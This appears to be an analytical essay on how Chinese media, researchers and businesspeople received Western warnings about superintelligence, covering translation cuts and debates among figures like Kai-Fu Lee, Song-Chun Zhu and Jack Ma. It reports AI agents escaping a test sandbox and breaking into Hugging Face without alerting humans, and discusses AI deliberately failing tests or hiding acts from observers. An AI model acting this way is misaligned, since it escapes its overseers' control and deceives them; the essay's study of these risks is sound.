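| *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang | States may deter one another from building superintelligence | 6 | Hundreds of thousands |
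| *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues | A scenario of a US–China race to superintelligence | More than 20 | Over 1 million |
| *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Dario Amodei | The main risks of powerful AI, and defences against them | More than 20 | Over 1 million |

Most of the articles had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and only six had more than 100,000. On Zhihu, threads about *AI 2027* reached nearly 200,000 views and threads about Amodei's essay nearly 280,000. These counts are high for long essays on a technical subject but low for a country with more than a billion internet users. Some of the interest in Aschenbrenner had little to do with safety, since a second wave of articles came a year later, when his hedge fund did well.

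The best summaries came from two WeChat accounts about AI, AI Era (新智元) and Synced (机器之心), each with millions of followers. Large financial and technology sites covered all four essays. State-affiliated bodies covered them much less. The Paper, a state-owned news site, picked up two of the essays, and a state-backed think tank discussed a third. But party-state media gave the subject some coverage. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), subtitled "Better slow than sorry", a People's Daily commentator interviews the Chinese researcher Zeng Yi about an international open letter calling for a temporary ban on superintelligence.

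Of Duff's 61 sources, 85% were neutral, taking no position on the claims in Amodei's essay. Duff also describes the overall pattern as "serious, sympathetic engagement", and some examples support this. AI Era summarised the essay within a day, compared the new powers to a sword of Damocles, and called Amodei gentle and elegant. A Zhihu user compared humanity to passengers discussing where to eat while the front of their car is already over the cliff. But a neutral summary shows only that the editor thought the essay worth reading. About nine sources did take a side, and Duff does not say which.

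Still, coverage has changed a lot since 2017. Xinhua reported Musk's conclusion then and cited several scientists who disagreed with it, while readers of AI Era or Synced could now follow the argument behind the warnings.

Chinese readers were less likely to read about their own country. Only 43% of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, which Duff regards as a central theme of all four essays. The share was 60% for *AI 2027* and 18% for *The Adolescence of Technology*. If each source dealt with one essay, roughly half of those on the other two must have mentioned it. Sources that mentioned the rivalry almost always did so in passing.

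### The first days of "AI 2027"

*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, a separate study, covers nine items about one of these texts, nearly all from 4 to 7 April 2025: one news article, a Zhihu thread, two videos and five blog posts. *AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, through a race in which both countries neglect safety. In one ending, the AI kills humanity with a biological weapon. In the other, a small American committee gets its AI under control in time and makes a deal with the weaker Chinese AI.

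AI Era published the news article on WeChat less than a day after the original, and it then appeared on Sina Finance and The Paper. In the headline, AI Era announced that the doomsday timeline had arrived and that humans would become "NPCs", the background characters in a video game. The article's timeline ran from the most expensive AI in the world in late 2025 to December 2027, when humans have only months left to control their own future. The editors were willing to frighten their readers with the end of human control, but they cut every entry about China, including the Chinese company, the Chinese spies and the race.

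Authors with fewer readers took more risks. One blogger covered the theft of American models and China's betrayal by its own AI, but lightly disguised China by calling it 东大 ("East Big"). He may not have lived in China, where the blogging service he used is often blocked. Another post kept the race, the theft and even Taiwan, but its title labelled it all science fiction. Two weeks later, the post had 24 views.

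People argued about the forecast in the Zhihu thread, which had about 155,000 views. One user took it more seriously because of Kokotajlo's record of accurate predictions, but remained critical of it. Others called it semi-science fiction or suspected it was written to influence American policy. Many objected to China's role as the villain, and one asked why former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, hated China when so many of its staff were Chinese. In the comments below the study, a reader similarly said that repeated references to China "stealing weights", the files that make up a trained model, sound to Chinese readers like more noise about how bad China is and put them off the rest.

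These findings are more mixed than Duff's. Timing explains some of the difference, since the earlier study covered only a few days and found few readers outside the Zhihu thread. The label "neutral" may explain more, because it fits a news summary much better than a thread of users arguing.

The study also draws too strong a conclusion from one of its cases. A Bilibili account posted 46 minutes of a three-hour podcast with two of the report's authors, leaving out the sections on the race with China and on AI systems that pursue the wrong aims. The study interprets the omissions as an editorial preference, but the account posted the first four sections in order and may have stopped there to keep the video short.

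### What one translation left out

Wallstreetcn's *Human civilization faces the most severe test! Anthropic CEO warns* (2026) shows in detail how such editing works. Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), a large Chinese financial news provider, followed its summary of Amodei's essay with what it called a full translation. Duff reports a single cut, the paragraph that names the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) as a threat. A comparison of Wallstreetcn's English version with the original turns up several more, all in the section on the use of AI to seize power:

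- Amodei lists the actors he worries about "in order of severity". The CCP comes first, and democracies with advanced AI come second. The translation keeps the words about severity and drops the first entry, so that democracies now head the list.
- The original says that "beyond China", most undemocratic countries are not leading AI players. Without those two words, the sentence leaves China out of the reckoning altogether.
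- Amodei describes four tools of autocracy. The one on AI surveillance, which mentions the CCP, is missing, and so is a remark on TikTok as CCP propaganda. A later sentence still refers back to three earlier tools, although only two are left.
- The demand that nobody sell chips to the CCP has gone, but the argument for it remains. The text therefore attacks "this sale" without having told the reader who is buying.

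The translation keeps other sensitive passages, including those saying that drones could be crucial in defending Taiwan, that China is several years behind in making advanced chips, and that there is no reason to give its AI industry a boost. It also keeps Amodei's comparison with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The cuts match mentions of the Party much more closely than discussion of China in general. Some changes may have come from translating the Chinese text back into English, but it is unlikely that these particular sentences were affected by chance.

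Others made smaller changes. A headhunting firm's translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities", and the technology account 硅星GenAI wrote of "misuse for seizing power" without saying who might seize it. All these versions keep the warning that AI may escape human control and a general warning about dictators, but they omit Amodei's main reason for wanting to keep chips from China. Readers would need that reason to judge whether he is worried about humanity, American power or both.

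### Who decides on the cuts?

Duff thinks individual writers and editors most likely made these choices without orders from the state. All four essays are freely accessible in China, and some sources openly discuss the passages on China. A standing order to every outlet should also have produced more uniform results than 60% for one essay and 18% for another. This does not rule out a private instruction to a particular newsroom. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* left that possibility open for AI Era's article but judged self-censorship the likely cause in general. Duff cites this earlier work, so the two findings are not independent.

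Duff's other suggestion is that readers of technology sites care more about the next model than about geopolitics. This is plausible for short summaries. Amodei discusses the Party mainly under one of his five risks, so someone summarizing his essay in a thousand words could leave it out without a political motive. The race is the plot of *AI 2027* and much harder to leave out. Some of the gap between 18% and 60% may therefore come from differences between the essays rather than from Chinese editors' caution.

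Fear of trouble explains Wallstreetcn's cuts much better than taste does, since they fall on the passages most likely to cause it. The site had room for almost all of a 19,000-word essay, and investors have good reason to care who may buy chips. Self-censorship is in any case hard to separate from state control.

Chinese censors did not block the original *AI 2027* website, although it describes a coup against the Party and a democratic revolution. The study suggests that censors concentrate on material that could mobilise large numbers of people. It also proposes treating censorship as a signal, since Beijing might block foreign forecasts and impose an official line if it came to see advanced AI as a matter of national security. In the comments, readers offered more mundane explanations. They said that the firewall works from a list of banned sites, that new sites can take months to be added,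 and that perhaps no censor had seen this one. Given these other possible reasons, a site staying open is weak evidence of what the leadership believes.

Duff's sample includes only sources that discuss one of four chosen essays, so it cannot show how many outlets ignored the subject. It would also miss any article that a platform had deleted before the search, which probably makes the coverage look safer and more uniform than what people wrote. The readers were mostly people who already followed AI. Duff draws on Sheehan's research into how Chinese experts bring foreign debates into regulation to suggest that commentators at AI Era and Synced may influence officials and AI developers. That is a reasonable guess, but the view counts do not show that the commentators influenced anyone in power.

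### From essays to an incident

Duff concluded in May 2026 that China had no coherent, state-led narrative about transformative AI. State media said more that summer, after an accident at OpenAI. In July the company gave a test of hacking skill to about 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Some escaped their closed environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. None of them alerted a human. On 26 August OpenAI and researchers from the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published separate reports on the incident. Both came with Chinese translations, so this time Chinese readers could read the text without relying on an editor in Beijing or Shanghai.

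ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* collects Chinese reactions to the incident. Science and Technology Daily, the science ministry's newspaper, reported on 29 August that powerful agents could already bypass technical controls and take dangerous actions no human had ordered. The report was strongly worded but technical, and it proposed no policy. On Weibo, state-led channels promoted the hashtag "OpenAI lost control of its model" and another about Hugging Face asking a Chinese model for help. Xinhua wrote that this model, GLM-5.2, had "saved the day". Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 because American models refused to process details of the attack, but it did so mostly to work out afterwards what had happened. ChinaTalk doubts that the patriotic angle needed an official order, since Chinese media know that nationalism attracts an audience.

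In 2026 the state press reported the danger that Musk had described to the governors, as a fault of American AI. The same story presented the Chinese model as the remedy. CGTN had also turned to China in 2017, when it followed Musk's warning with an account of Chinese progress.

A day after the ministry's newspaper, a more authoritative outlet attacked Amodei, one of the people giving the warnings. Seven months earlier, AI Era had described him as gentle and elegant. Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a commentary channel under the state broadcaster CCTV, began with his hopes that AI would cure diseases, double lifespans and end poverty. It then asked how Anthropic, a company convinced that it was saving humanity, had come to stand for "overreach, surveillance, and hegemony". According to ChinaTalk's summary of the rest, the channel diagnosed an "American disease", a belief in one's own moral superiority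 that leaves no room for self-doubt, and accused Anthropic of passing off commercial competition as a safety problem.

Yuyuan Tantian's commentary asked for a scientific definition of a safety threat that both countries could accept. It did not deny that AI could be dangerous, and a single commentary does not show that there was a campaign. The newsletter Sinocism translated its word *anquan* as "security" in several places, but ChinaTalk argued that it should be "safety".

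## Why did leading Chinese researchers and businesspeople dismiss the warnings?

Chinese researchers and investors who rejected Hawking's and Musk's warnings gave their fullest reasons between 2017 and 2019. They argued that superhuman machines were too far off to matter, that Hawking was no authority on AI, that existing systems could do only narrow tasks, and that people would always stay in control. William Wang had made some of these points in 2015, but the later versions came from more prominent people and were often better.

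### Two poles of opinion

Zhu Yehua surveyed the dispute in the science journal 科技导报 (*Science & Technology Review*) in July 2017, just after Musk's speech to the American governors. Zhu described two poles of opinion on whether AI would threaten humanity, and placed Musk and Hawking among those who believed it eventually would. But the only quotation from Hawking was about jobs. It came from a 2016 newspaper article in which he expected unemployment to spread from factories to the middle class. Zhu did not explain how a machine might threaten humanity as a whole.

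John Cioffi, an American pioneer of broadband, took the opposite view, telling a Chinese internet conference that month that nobody needed to worry about the singularity yet. Deng Zhidong, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, had given the journal a fuller argument in 2016. Deng accepted that deep learning had made great advances since 2012, but only in weak AI for particular fields. He argued that AlphaGo won because it had data from tens of millions of games, so its victory was not evidence that machines would overtake human wisdom. By late 2017 DeepMind had a version that still needed a great many games but produced all of them by playing itself.

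Wang Feiyue and Yi Jianqiang, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, told People's Daily that AI would change people's jobs rather than eliminate them. Wang called AI a new kind of tool and expected that workers would still have to monitor its performance. None of the researchers and businesspeople who dismissed the warnings discussed whether people could control a machine smarter than themselves.

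Zhu Yehua's article opened with Kai-Fu Lee's recent piece in the New York Times and later listed him right after Hawking and Musk among those who saw a threat, although Lee had set aside their main worry. The journal also quoted him as writing that AI is not entirely subject to human will (并不完全以人类的意志为转移). In English he had written only that AI products would transform the world, "not always for the better". The Chinese wording may be Lee's own, but next to Hawking and Musk it made him sound worried about loss of control.

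### "Hundreds of years, if ever"

In *The Real Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, printed in the New York Times on 24 June 2017, Lee called the singularity and machine control over humans interesting but "not pressing". He wrote that they might not arise for hundreds of years, if ever, because nobody knew a path from the best existing tools, such as AlphaGo, to general AI. He described those tools as something like a spreadsheet on steroids. They use a mass of information from one domain, such as loan repayments, to decide a single case, such as whether to lend to a particular person, in pursuit of a goal that people have set.

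Lee saw the real threat in what these tools would do to work and to the balance of power between countries:

1. AI will eliminate many jobs, from bank tellers to radiologists. Unlike the Industrial Revolution, it will not put other jobs in their place.
2. The profits will go to the companies that make and use AI. Governments will have to tax them heavily to pay for retraining, a conditional basic income and "service jobs of love", such as taking an old person to the doctor.
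3. Most of these companies will be American or Chinese. More data makes a better product, which brings in more data and talent, so the leaders keep pulling ahead.
4. Other countries will have too little to tax. To keep their people out of poverty, they will have to accept welfare money from the United States or China in return for access to their markets, and so become economic dependents.

All four steps could be true even if the singularity were near, and a reader who accepts them could still want research on controlling superintelligence. The case for ignoring Hawking therefore depends entirely on the estimate of "hundreds of years". Lee offered no calculation for that figure. He inferred it from the lack of a known path, which is weak evidence of how soon someone might find one.

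Lee also defined general AI very demandingly, as a machine that is self-aware and feels emotions as well as reasoning with common sense across many fields. Hawking's warning applies even to a machine that has only the reasoning ability. In a talk at the University of Hong Kong that year, quoted in HKU (2017), Lee pointed out that AlphaGo felt no joy when it beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie, and that existing algorithms had no desire to preserve their lives. But as Russell and colleagues had pointed out, a machine can resist being switched off without any love of life. AlphaGo could not resist when Google shut it down, because it could do nothing except place stones on a board.

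Even a distant danger may call for early work if the work takes long enough or nobody can tell how much time is left. Lee reasoned this way about unemployment when he wanted governments to rethink taxes and education before the jobs had gone. Language Log's *The Real Threat of AI*, a post on an American linguistics blog, found his case plausible but suspected that progress might be slower than he suggested. It noted that the mathematician Norbert Wiener had predicted mass unemployment from automatic machines in 1950, far too early. The history of premature alarms therefore counts against Lee's warning as well as Hawking's.

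Zhang Zhiying soon reported the article for the Chinese news site Huanqiu (环球网), but left out the "may" in Lee's guess. In the report, Lee said that even if machines did one day become self-aware or control humans, it would be hundreds of years from now. In November 2019 the former diplomat Fu Ying told a forum in Beijing that "as everyone knows" humanity was still far from superintelligence. Henry Kissinger and Google's former head Eric Schmidt also spoke at the forum.

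### The physicist who had never studied AI

In an essay of some 40,000 Chinese characters in late 2017, Song-Chun Zhu complained that Hawking was treated as an authority on AI. Zhu, then a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, was a leading researcher in computer vision, the field that teaches machines to interpret images. Relatives and friends kept sending him startling headlines on WeChat. He wrote that a physicist who had worked on black holes in the 1970s and had never studied AI was wheeled out from time to time to predict the end of humanity. He did not name Hawking, but the description clearly referred to him.

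Zhu was just as rude about the industry's boasting. That September a news report had called a visiting American professor the founding father of AI, although the field began in 1956, around the time the professor was born. The same month, he heard two radio presenters say that a Facebook programmer had found two computers chatting in a language they had invented. According to the presenters, a superintelligence was improving itself by the second until someone pulled the plug and saved mankind. Zhu compared all this to a game of Chinese whispers, in which a story grows with each retelling until the people who started it frighten themselves.

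This was a fair criticism of the media, and it gives a reason not to take Hawking's word for a forecast. But much of the Beijing speech came from a document that Stuart Russell, an AI researcher, helped write, so dismissing Hawking as a physicist doesn't answer the argument. Zhu himself wrote in his essay that most AI professors know only one of the field's six main areas, and often only one problem within it, like the blind men who each feel a different part of the elephant. People with such narrow expertise may not be good judges of where the whole field is going.

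Specialists disagreed, but not along national lines. A Western AI expert rejected Hawking's prediction in *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*. In a discussion among Chinese AI leaders, translated by ChinaTalk, one speaker asked whether the field should spend 10 or 15 per cent of its research money on safety, because the technology might lead to human extinction.

### Parrots and crows

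Zhu had a much stronger argument from his own field. In 2015 he watched a robot contest near Los Angeles, where an American military research agency offered a first prize of two million dollars. The robots drove a car, opened a door, closed a valve and climbed stairs in a smoke-filled mock disaster. Zhu was impressed until he learned that students were controlling nearly every movement from out of sight, with one assigned to each part of the task. If an operator misjudged a distance by a centimetre, the robot's hand missed the door handle. Operators also reacted too late when a robot's foot slipped, because they could not feel it.

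Zhu concluded that AI lacked common sense, the everyday knowledge of objects and people from which a learner works out the rest. He put the chatbots of 2017 in the same class as parrots, which can repeat a sentence but cannot connect the words to anything in the world. He contrasted them with a wild crow that researchers had filmed in Japan. The crow could not crack a nut, even by dropping it from the air, so it left the nut on the road for cars to run over. Because eating in traffic was dangerous, it then worked out how the lights, cars and pedestrians were connected. It dropped its nut from a wire above a zebra crossing and walked out to eat when the cars had stopped.

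Nobody had trained the crow on millions of labelled examples, and it had to avoid fatal mistakes. Its brain is less than a hundredth the size of a human one and runs on 0.1 to 0.2 watts.

Machines of the time learned in nearly the opposite way, which Zhu called "big data, small task". An engineer picks one job, such as recognising faces, and writes a formula that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones. A program then adjusts the millions of numbers inside a model until it scores well on a very large set of examples. The resulting model is good only at that job, and Zhu compared expecting more of it to planting melons and expecting beans. Some robots that had learned to pick up a block failed when someone moved it, and programs that had mastered a video game had to learn it again when the picture changed.

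He instead wanted "small data, big tasks", meaning many different jobs with few examples of each. His laboratory had a program that needed only one demonstration of shovelling earth. It chose a shovel from a set of tools. When the researchers left only household objects, it chose a pan and then a cup, and it marked where to hold them.

Some businesspeople agreed that AI was limited. Chen Xiaoliang, the founder of an AI company, joked at a science forum that AI products contained as much intelligence as the human labour that went into them (SELF, 2018). He was punning on the Chinese word for "artificial", which also means manual work.

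Zhu's criticism described the AI of 2017 well, but it is less reassuring than it seems. He asked whether real AI was far away and answered that it was not necessarily so, because the crow proved that a solution existed and researchers only had to look in the right direction. His ideal machine was also more worrying than AlphaGo. *Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan, 2025) reports that in January 2025 he listed three requirements for general AI: it must handle unlimited tasks, notice for itself what needs doing, and make its own decisions based on values.

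Zhu proposed that such a machine should imagine how people would react before it acts, and go ahead only if they would approve. He drew the idea from the character 德, "virtue", which he read as a crossroads, a heart, and ten eyes looking on. At a closed meeting where professors of ethics, cognitive science and AI argued about whether robots would endanger humanity, he once told them that the ancient Chinese had solved the problem in this character.

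This works only while others can see what the robot does. Elsewhere in the essay, Zhu described birds that check whether they are being watched before they hide food, and explained that deception relies on the same ability to read other minds. A robot that can predict disapproval could therefore hide an act instead of refraining from it.

### What had changed by late 2026

Progress in AI has made the arguments that advanced AI is distant and that AI is narrow outdated. In 2017 Kai-Fu Lee called AI poorly suited to creativity and planning. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The Lean community certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), using a language in which a computer checks every step.

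The other example, ARC-AGI-3, bears on Zhu's complaint about game-playing programs. It tests players on unfamiliar games without explaining the rules. When it came out in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best models scored under 1 per cent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes these results from ARC Prize, which runs the test.

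Both systems grew out of the big-data method that Zhu had rejected. He was right that a model learns only what improves its score. But language models learn by predicting text, and that task turned out to be broad, because doing it well draws on almost everything people write about. Some Chinese scientists kept their doubts for years. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes continued Chinese funding for other routes to general AI. In 2025 Zhu was still arguing that large models and computing power were not the only way.

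Neither result involves a robot finding food in traffic, so they don't address that part of Zhu's challenge. Hawking's argument does not depend on it, because designing a better machine is mostly desk work. The two results also don't prove that Hawking was right about the danger. A highly intelligent machine could still follow instructions, so anyone who warns of extinction has to show that the machine's aims would conflict with ours and that people could not correct it in time.

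### The "clash between the two Mas"

Jack Ma of Alibaba dismissed the warnings on grounds that did not depend on superintelligence being far off. He met Musk on stage at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 29 August 2019. Chinese media called it the "clash between the two Mas", according to CGTN (2019), because Musk's Chinese name also begins with "Ma". Caixin's *When Elon Met Jack* (2019) lists Mars and the future of education among their other subjects. Boreham and Ding's *Musk, Ma differ on status of computers vs humans* includes the full transcript.

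Musk said that AI would be to people as people are to chimpanzees, who cannot really understand humans. Ma replied that he was "not a tech guy" and that those who worried had "college smartness", while people like himself were street smart and never scared. Musk said that this sounded like famous last words.

Ma thought it was impossible for machines to control people, because people had invented them. He also argued that human beings could not make even a mosquito, let alone something smarter than themselves. He accepted that machines would become much more "clever" than people, meaning that they would know more and calculate faster, but he thought people were "smart", which came from experience. He expected machines to do better wherever there was order and logic, and people to do better where there was none, as in love.

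Musk flatly disagreed that people could never make anything smarter than themselves, and pointed out that humans had not always existed. Evolution produced them without having any intelligence, so a maker doesn't have to be smarter than what it makes. Ma may well be right about love, but that wouldn't keep people in control. A machine could plan better than people without loving them, which is roughly what Hawking feared. Ma also said that competing with a computer at Go was as stupid as racing a car. But a driver decides where a car goes, which is why nobody fears cars for being faster than people.

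Ma was more persuasive on mistakes. He said AI would bring human errors, not disasters, and that people would correct the errors and improve. This is how most technologies have become safer. The accident at OpenAI in July 2026 gives him some support, since people survived it, studied it and published what they found. But his argument depends on people still being able to make corrections after the worst mistake, and they could not do so if they had lost control of AI. Correction also requires someone to look for the errors, and Ma's own policy was never to worry about things he could not solve and to let other people solve them.

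Musk's argument was also weak. He guaranteed that computers would soon surpass people "in every single way" unless civilisation ended first. His evidence was that computers had progressed from draughts to chess to Go, each with far more possible positions than the last, and he treated reality as the game with the most. Zhu's essay contains a better answer than any Ma gave. A move on a Go board has one certain result, whereas an action in the world can turn out in many ways, so success at Go does not guarantee success in the world.

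### Business interests

Ma had been far less optimistic two years earlier, in 2017. Zhang Zhiying's report on Lee's article paired it with Ma's warnings that AI might cause a third world war and that people would grow unhappier over the next thirty years as it destroyed jobs. In Shanghai, he looked forward to a twelve-hour working week. Alibaba was investing heavily in AI at both times, so business interest alone does not explain his change of tone.

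Alibaba has since moved far from Ma's view that people could not make anything smarter than themselves. In February 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, named artificial general intelligence (roughly, human-level AI) as its "primary objective", according to *Alibaba's Jack Ma wants AI to serve, not lord over, humans* (Ding, 2025). Two months later Ma told Alibaba's staff that they were trying to make machines think like us and "do things we can't". He added that technologists were responsible for ensuring that AI supported humankind.

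Lee also had money in AI. Writing for American readers, he imagined the profits of a company that could issue 30 million loans a year with almost no human involvement, and added in brackets that his venture capital firm had invested in such a company. Zhang Zhiying's Chinese report kept the loan company but left out the investment, and reported him as saying instead that all this was already happening.

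Zhu had a scientific stake in the debate, because every doubt about big data supported his own approach. The Guardian's *'I have to do it'* (2025) reports that he moved back to China in 2020 and by 2023 was urging the government to pursue AI with the urgency of a nuclear weapons programme.

Self-interest can also influence the warnings. According to a commentary from CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University, American talk of "existential risks" from the most advanced models presents US technology giants as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it.

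A speaker's financial interest is a reason to check an argument more carefully, but it does not refute the argument. Some businesspeople also said things that did not suit their interests. Hongjiang Zhang of Kingsoft predicted in 2017 that AI would surpass people, and Lee called in his article for high taxes on the companies his firm existed to fund.

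## Which Chinese thinkers took the danger seriously, and on what grounds?

Some Chinese scientists and scholars accepted that AI might one day dominate or destroy humanity, including the historian of science Jiang Xiaoyuan, the philosopher Zhao Tingyang and, with an important condition, the machine-learning researcher Zhou Zhihua. Each made his own argument rather than simply repeating Hawking, Musk or Bostrom. Jiang's began with unemployment. Zhou and Zhao thought the danger would come from machines that became conscious, whereas many skeptics dismissed the danger because machines were not conscious.

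### Jiang Xiaoyuan and the tiger cub

Jiang, who then headed the institute for the history of science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, accepted being called a pessimist about technology. In 2015 he said that strong AI might take decades but superintelligence would follow quickly, so people would start to lose control at the first stage and have none left at the second. This forecast was familiar from Western writing on the singularity.

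Jiang's own argument came out at a public discussion in Shanghai on 8 July 2017, before an audience of about 300. Wenhui Daily (2017), in *人工智能:边原创冲刺边伦理"刹车"* ("AI: sprint for originality, but with an ethical brake"), printed the exchange. The other speakers were Wei Hui, a computer scientist at Fudan University, Lin Longnian, a brain researcher at East China Normal University, and the moderator Yu Hai, a professor of social policy at Fudan. Jiang reasoned as follows:

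1. AI experts tell worried workers that a new technology destroys old jobs but creates new ones.
2. The same experts say that AI could take over more than 90 per cent of jobs. The new jobs may be among them.
3. Widespread unemployment would make society unstable beyond repair.
4. In the end, AI might even destroy humanity.

Jiang's question about the 90 per cent is a good one, and nobody on the stage answered it. But he did not explain how unrest would lead to machines destroying people. Lin Di (2018) reported in *科幻作家刘慈欣:AI何时控制人类?* ("Science-fiction writer Liu Cixin: when will AI control humans?") that Liu doubted unemployment would do lasting damage. He thought society could survive riots over lost jobs, because history was full of such riots. He was more worried by the comfortable outcome, in which machines do most of the work and the economic and political order changes completely.

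Jiang had a better argument about timing. He compared AI to a tiger cub whose owners say it is still small and far from eating anyone. He said it would make more sense to think about the danger before deciding to raise a tiger. This is also a reply to Kai-Fu Lee's view that superintelligence was hundreds of years away and therefore not pressing, because a decision not to build something is easiest to make early.

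Wei told Jiang that researchers still had a shallow understanding of the harms and would therefore keep pushing the technology forward. When Jiang asked whether he saw a problem with that, Wei said yes. He gave the example of a driverless car that checks the traffic lights on a website because its camera confuses them with other red and green objects. A hacker could change the signals and cause a crash, but a designer who had never tried the method would want to try it.

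Asked whether AI would wipe out humanity, Lin put the chances at 50 per cent that humans would destroy AI and 50 per cent that AI would destroy humans. Jiang asked why, in that case, anyone should develop AI now. Lin replied that American and British scientists would carry on without China, which would fall behind and be beaten as it had been a century earlier.

Jiang believed that AI might destroy humanity but still supported building it. Although he had just said that some technologies must be stopped at the source, he agreed that with AI, "if we don't do it, others will." His new book classed AI as a controversial technology that China now has no choice but to develop. He thought China should approach military AI in the same spirit as its early programme to build nuclear weapons and a satellite. He pointed out that Einstein had urged the United States to build the atomic bomb and later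 called for a ban on its use.

Jiang did mention Hawking that day, but only for his philosophy of science.

### Does a machine need consciousness to do harm?

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari had spoken in Beijing two days before the Shanghai discussion. An engineer in the audience asked about his forecast that inorganic beings would gradually replace organic ones. Yu, who described himself as trained in philosophy and the humanities, thought Harari had contradicted himself. The newspaper's second report on the event (2017) gives his argument:

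1. As Harari himself says, machines have intelligence but no consciousness.
2. A machine without consciousness may learn what people like. It cannot understand why they are happy or angry, why they love *Hamlet* or *Dream of the Red Chamber*, or what they believe in.
3. Algorithms may be able to manage most people, whose habits are largely mechanical. They cannot manage the few whose minds follow no algorithm and who invent the algorithms.
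4. Nobody can know yet whether those few could give machines a "heart". Because humanity's survival depends on it, future people will not let their own creation end them.

Yu concedes a lot in the third step, since a machine that could manage most of humanity would already be very powerful. The second step may be true, but a machine could harm someone without knowing why they love *Hamlet*. If a system could plan well enough in the real world and had a goal that conflicted with ours, its lack of feelings would not protect us. For his argument to hold, Yu would have to show that such planning requires consciousness, which he did not try to do.

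Yu's trust in future people also met opposition on stage. Wei wanted the law to treat machine consciousness like human cloning, so that researchers would have to brake once they came close to simulating consciousness. Lin answered that conscious robots would be a very important line of research, in which every country would invest heavily. Jiang objected that an AI with bad intentions might avoid alarming anyone by deliberately failing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Researchers would then not know when to brake.

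An earlier essay, *"强人工智能"将如何改变世界* (2016) ("How 'strong AI' will change the world"), used more exact terms. It argued that AlphaGo was a tool because it had neither intentionality, the capacity for its states to be about something for it, nor qualia, the felt side of experience. Any "loss of control" would therefore be like losing control of an aeroplane, a dam or nuclear power. This version at least allows that unconscious machines can do great harm. The comparison fails for a system that pursues a goal, because such a system, unlike a broken dam, might look for ways around the engineers trying to repair it.

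In London in September 2023, Harari based his warning on AI's ability to make decisions instead of on consciousness. According to Fortune China (2023), he called AI the first tool that can make decisions by itself, whereas people had decided to bomb Hiroshima. He compared it to an alien species arriving from California that might cure cancer but would take control of the world from humans. An action that no person chose is enough to raise the problem of control, even if, as a philosopher could object, software does not really decide anything. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, people could see that something had gone wrong without knowing whether the agents were conscious.

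Liu Cixin gave an example of control without consciousness in October 2018, at a private event of the investment firm IDG Capital, where his title was "chief imagination officer". He said that forces of humanity's own making might have ruled people since ancient times. Taking the idea from Harari's *Sapiens*, he suggested that wheat had tamed humans more than humans had tamed wheat, because farmers plough, water and kill pests so that it can multiply. He said that people don't notice wheat's control over them, and that AI's control may also have quietly begun.

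Wheat, which has neither consciousness nor intelligence, is a good counterexample to Yu, but it doesn't illustrate catastrophe well, since the people who depended on it multiplied too. Liu thought real AI was still a long way off. He would recognise it in a machine that could pass the Turing test but pretended to fail, as Jiang had suggested, or in an AlphaGo that lost to Ke Jie and hit him over the head with the board.

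Other philosophers questioned whether machines must remain unconscious. Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun, in *从单智慧体社会到多智慧体社会* ("From a homo-intelligence society to a hetero-intelligence society"), draw on functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by what it does, not what it is made of. If functionalism is right, silicon could support consciousness as well as carbon does. They still think humans and AI could live in harmony. So consciousness might make a machine more dangerous, less dangerous or neither, depending on what the machine wanted.

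The researcher Zeng Yi came closer to Bostrom in a February 2026 interview with China Daily. He said superintelligence might have independent cognition, but also that even small differences between its goals and human values could lead to catastrophe, because its capabilities would amplify them. This concern applies whether or not the system is conscious.

### Zhou Zhihua and Zhao Tingyang

In 2016, Zhou Zhihua dismissed the threat by saying that an aeroplane would never have chicks. Two years later, he reportedly argued in an essay that nobody should build strong AI. The two positions are compatible, as he showed at a forum of Chinese scientists that Zhao Weijie (2022) recorded in *Inspired, but not mimicking*. Zhou again used the example of the aeroplane, which flies without copying a bird, and said that computer scientists likewise want tools that "obey and help humans". He saw no need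 for self-conscious organisms, which might disobey people or even replace them on this planet.

Zhou thus agreed with Hawking about one kind of machine but disagreed about the kind he was building, though he cited no Western warning. He thought the public felt threatened because it didn't know that most AI researchers only wanted to make tools, and that scientists should therefore explain their work better.

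Zhou's argument is weakest where it separates tools from organisms. He treated consciousness as something researchers would have to set out to create. But modern AI systems acquire many abilities in training that nobody designed one by one, so good intentions do not guarantee a harmless result. A tool without consciousness may also disobey if it has learned a goal its makers did not intend. Zhou saw "no need" to create conscious AI, but that offers little protection when others see a need. At the same forum, the psychologist Fu Xiaolan said that AI would seem to need self-consciousness to work with people as a counterpart. Zhou replied that a program could show emotion without having it. In *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, a Chinese survey by Zeng and Sun (2023), most respondents wanted strong AI developed.

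Tan Tieniu, a specialist in pattern recognition, agreed with Zhou but thought that an AI with the full range of human intelligence was neither possible nor necessary. He thought AI could be a devil or an angel, depending on who used it. The Marxist scholar Yuan Wei, in *人工智能:统治人类还是服务人类?* ("AI: to rule humans or to serve them?"), argued that the outcome depended instead on the system of production in which people use AI.

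The forum's chairman, the computer scientist Lin Huimin, went further and denied that computers could extend their own capabilities. He cited a proof that no computer can generate programs automatically from arbitrary requirements. The proof rules out a method that works for every possible requirement, but not the self-improvement that Hawking's argument depends on. To improve itself, a machine only has to write some useful programs, as AI systems now do every day.

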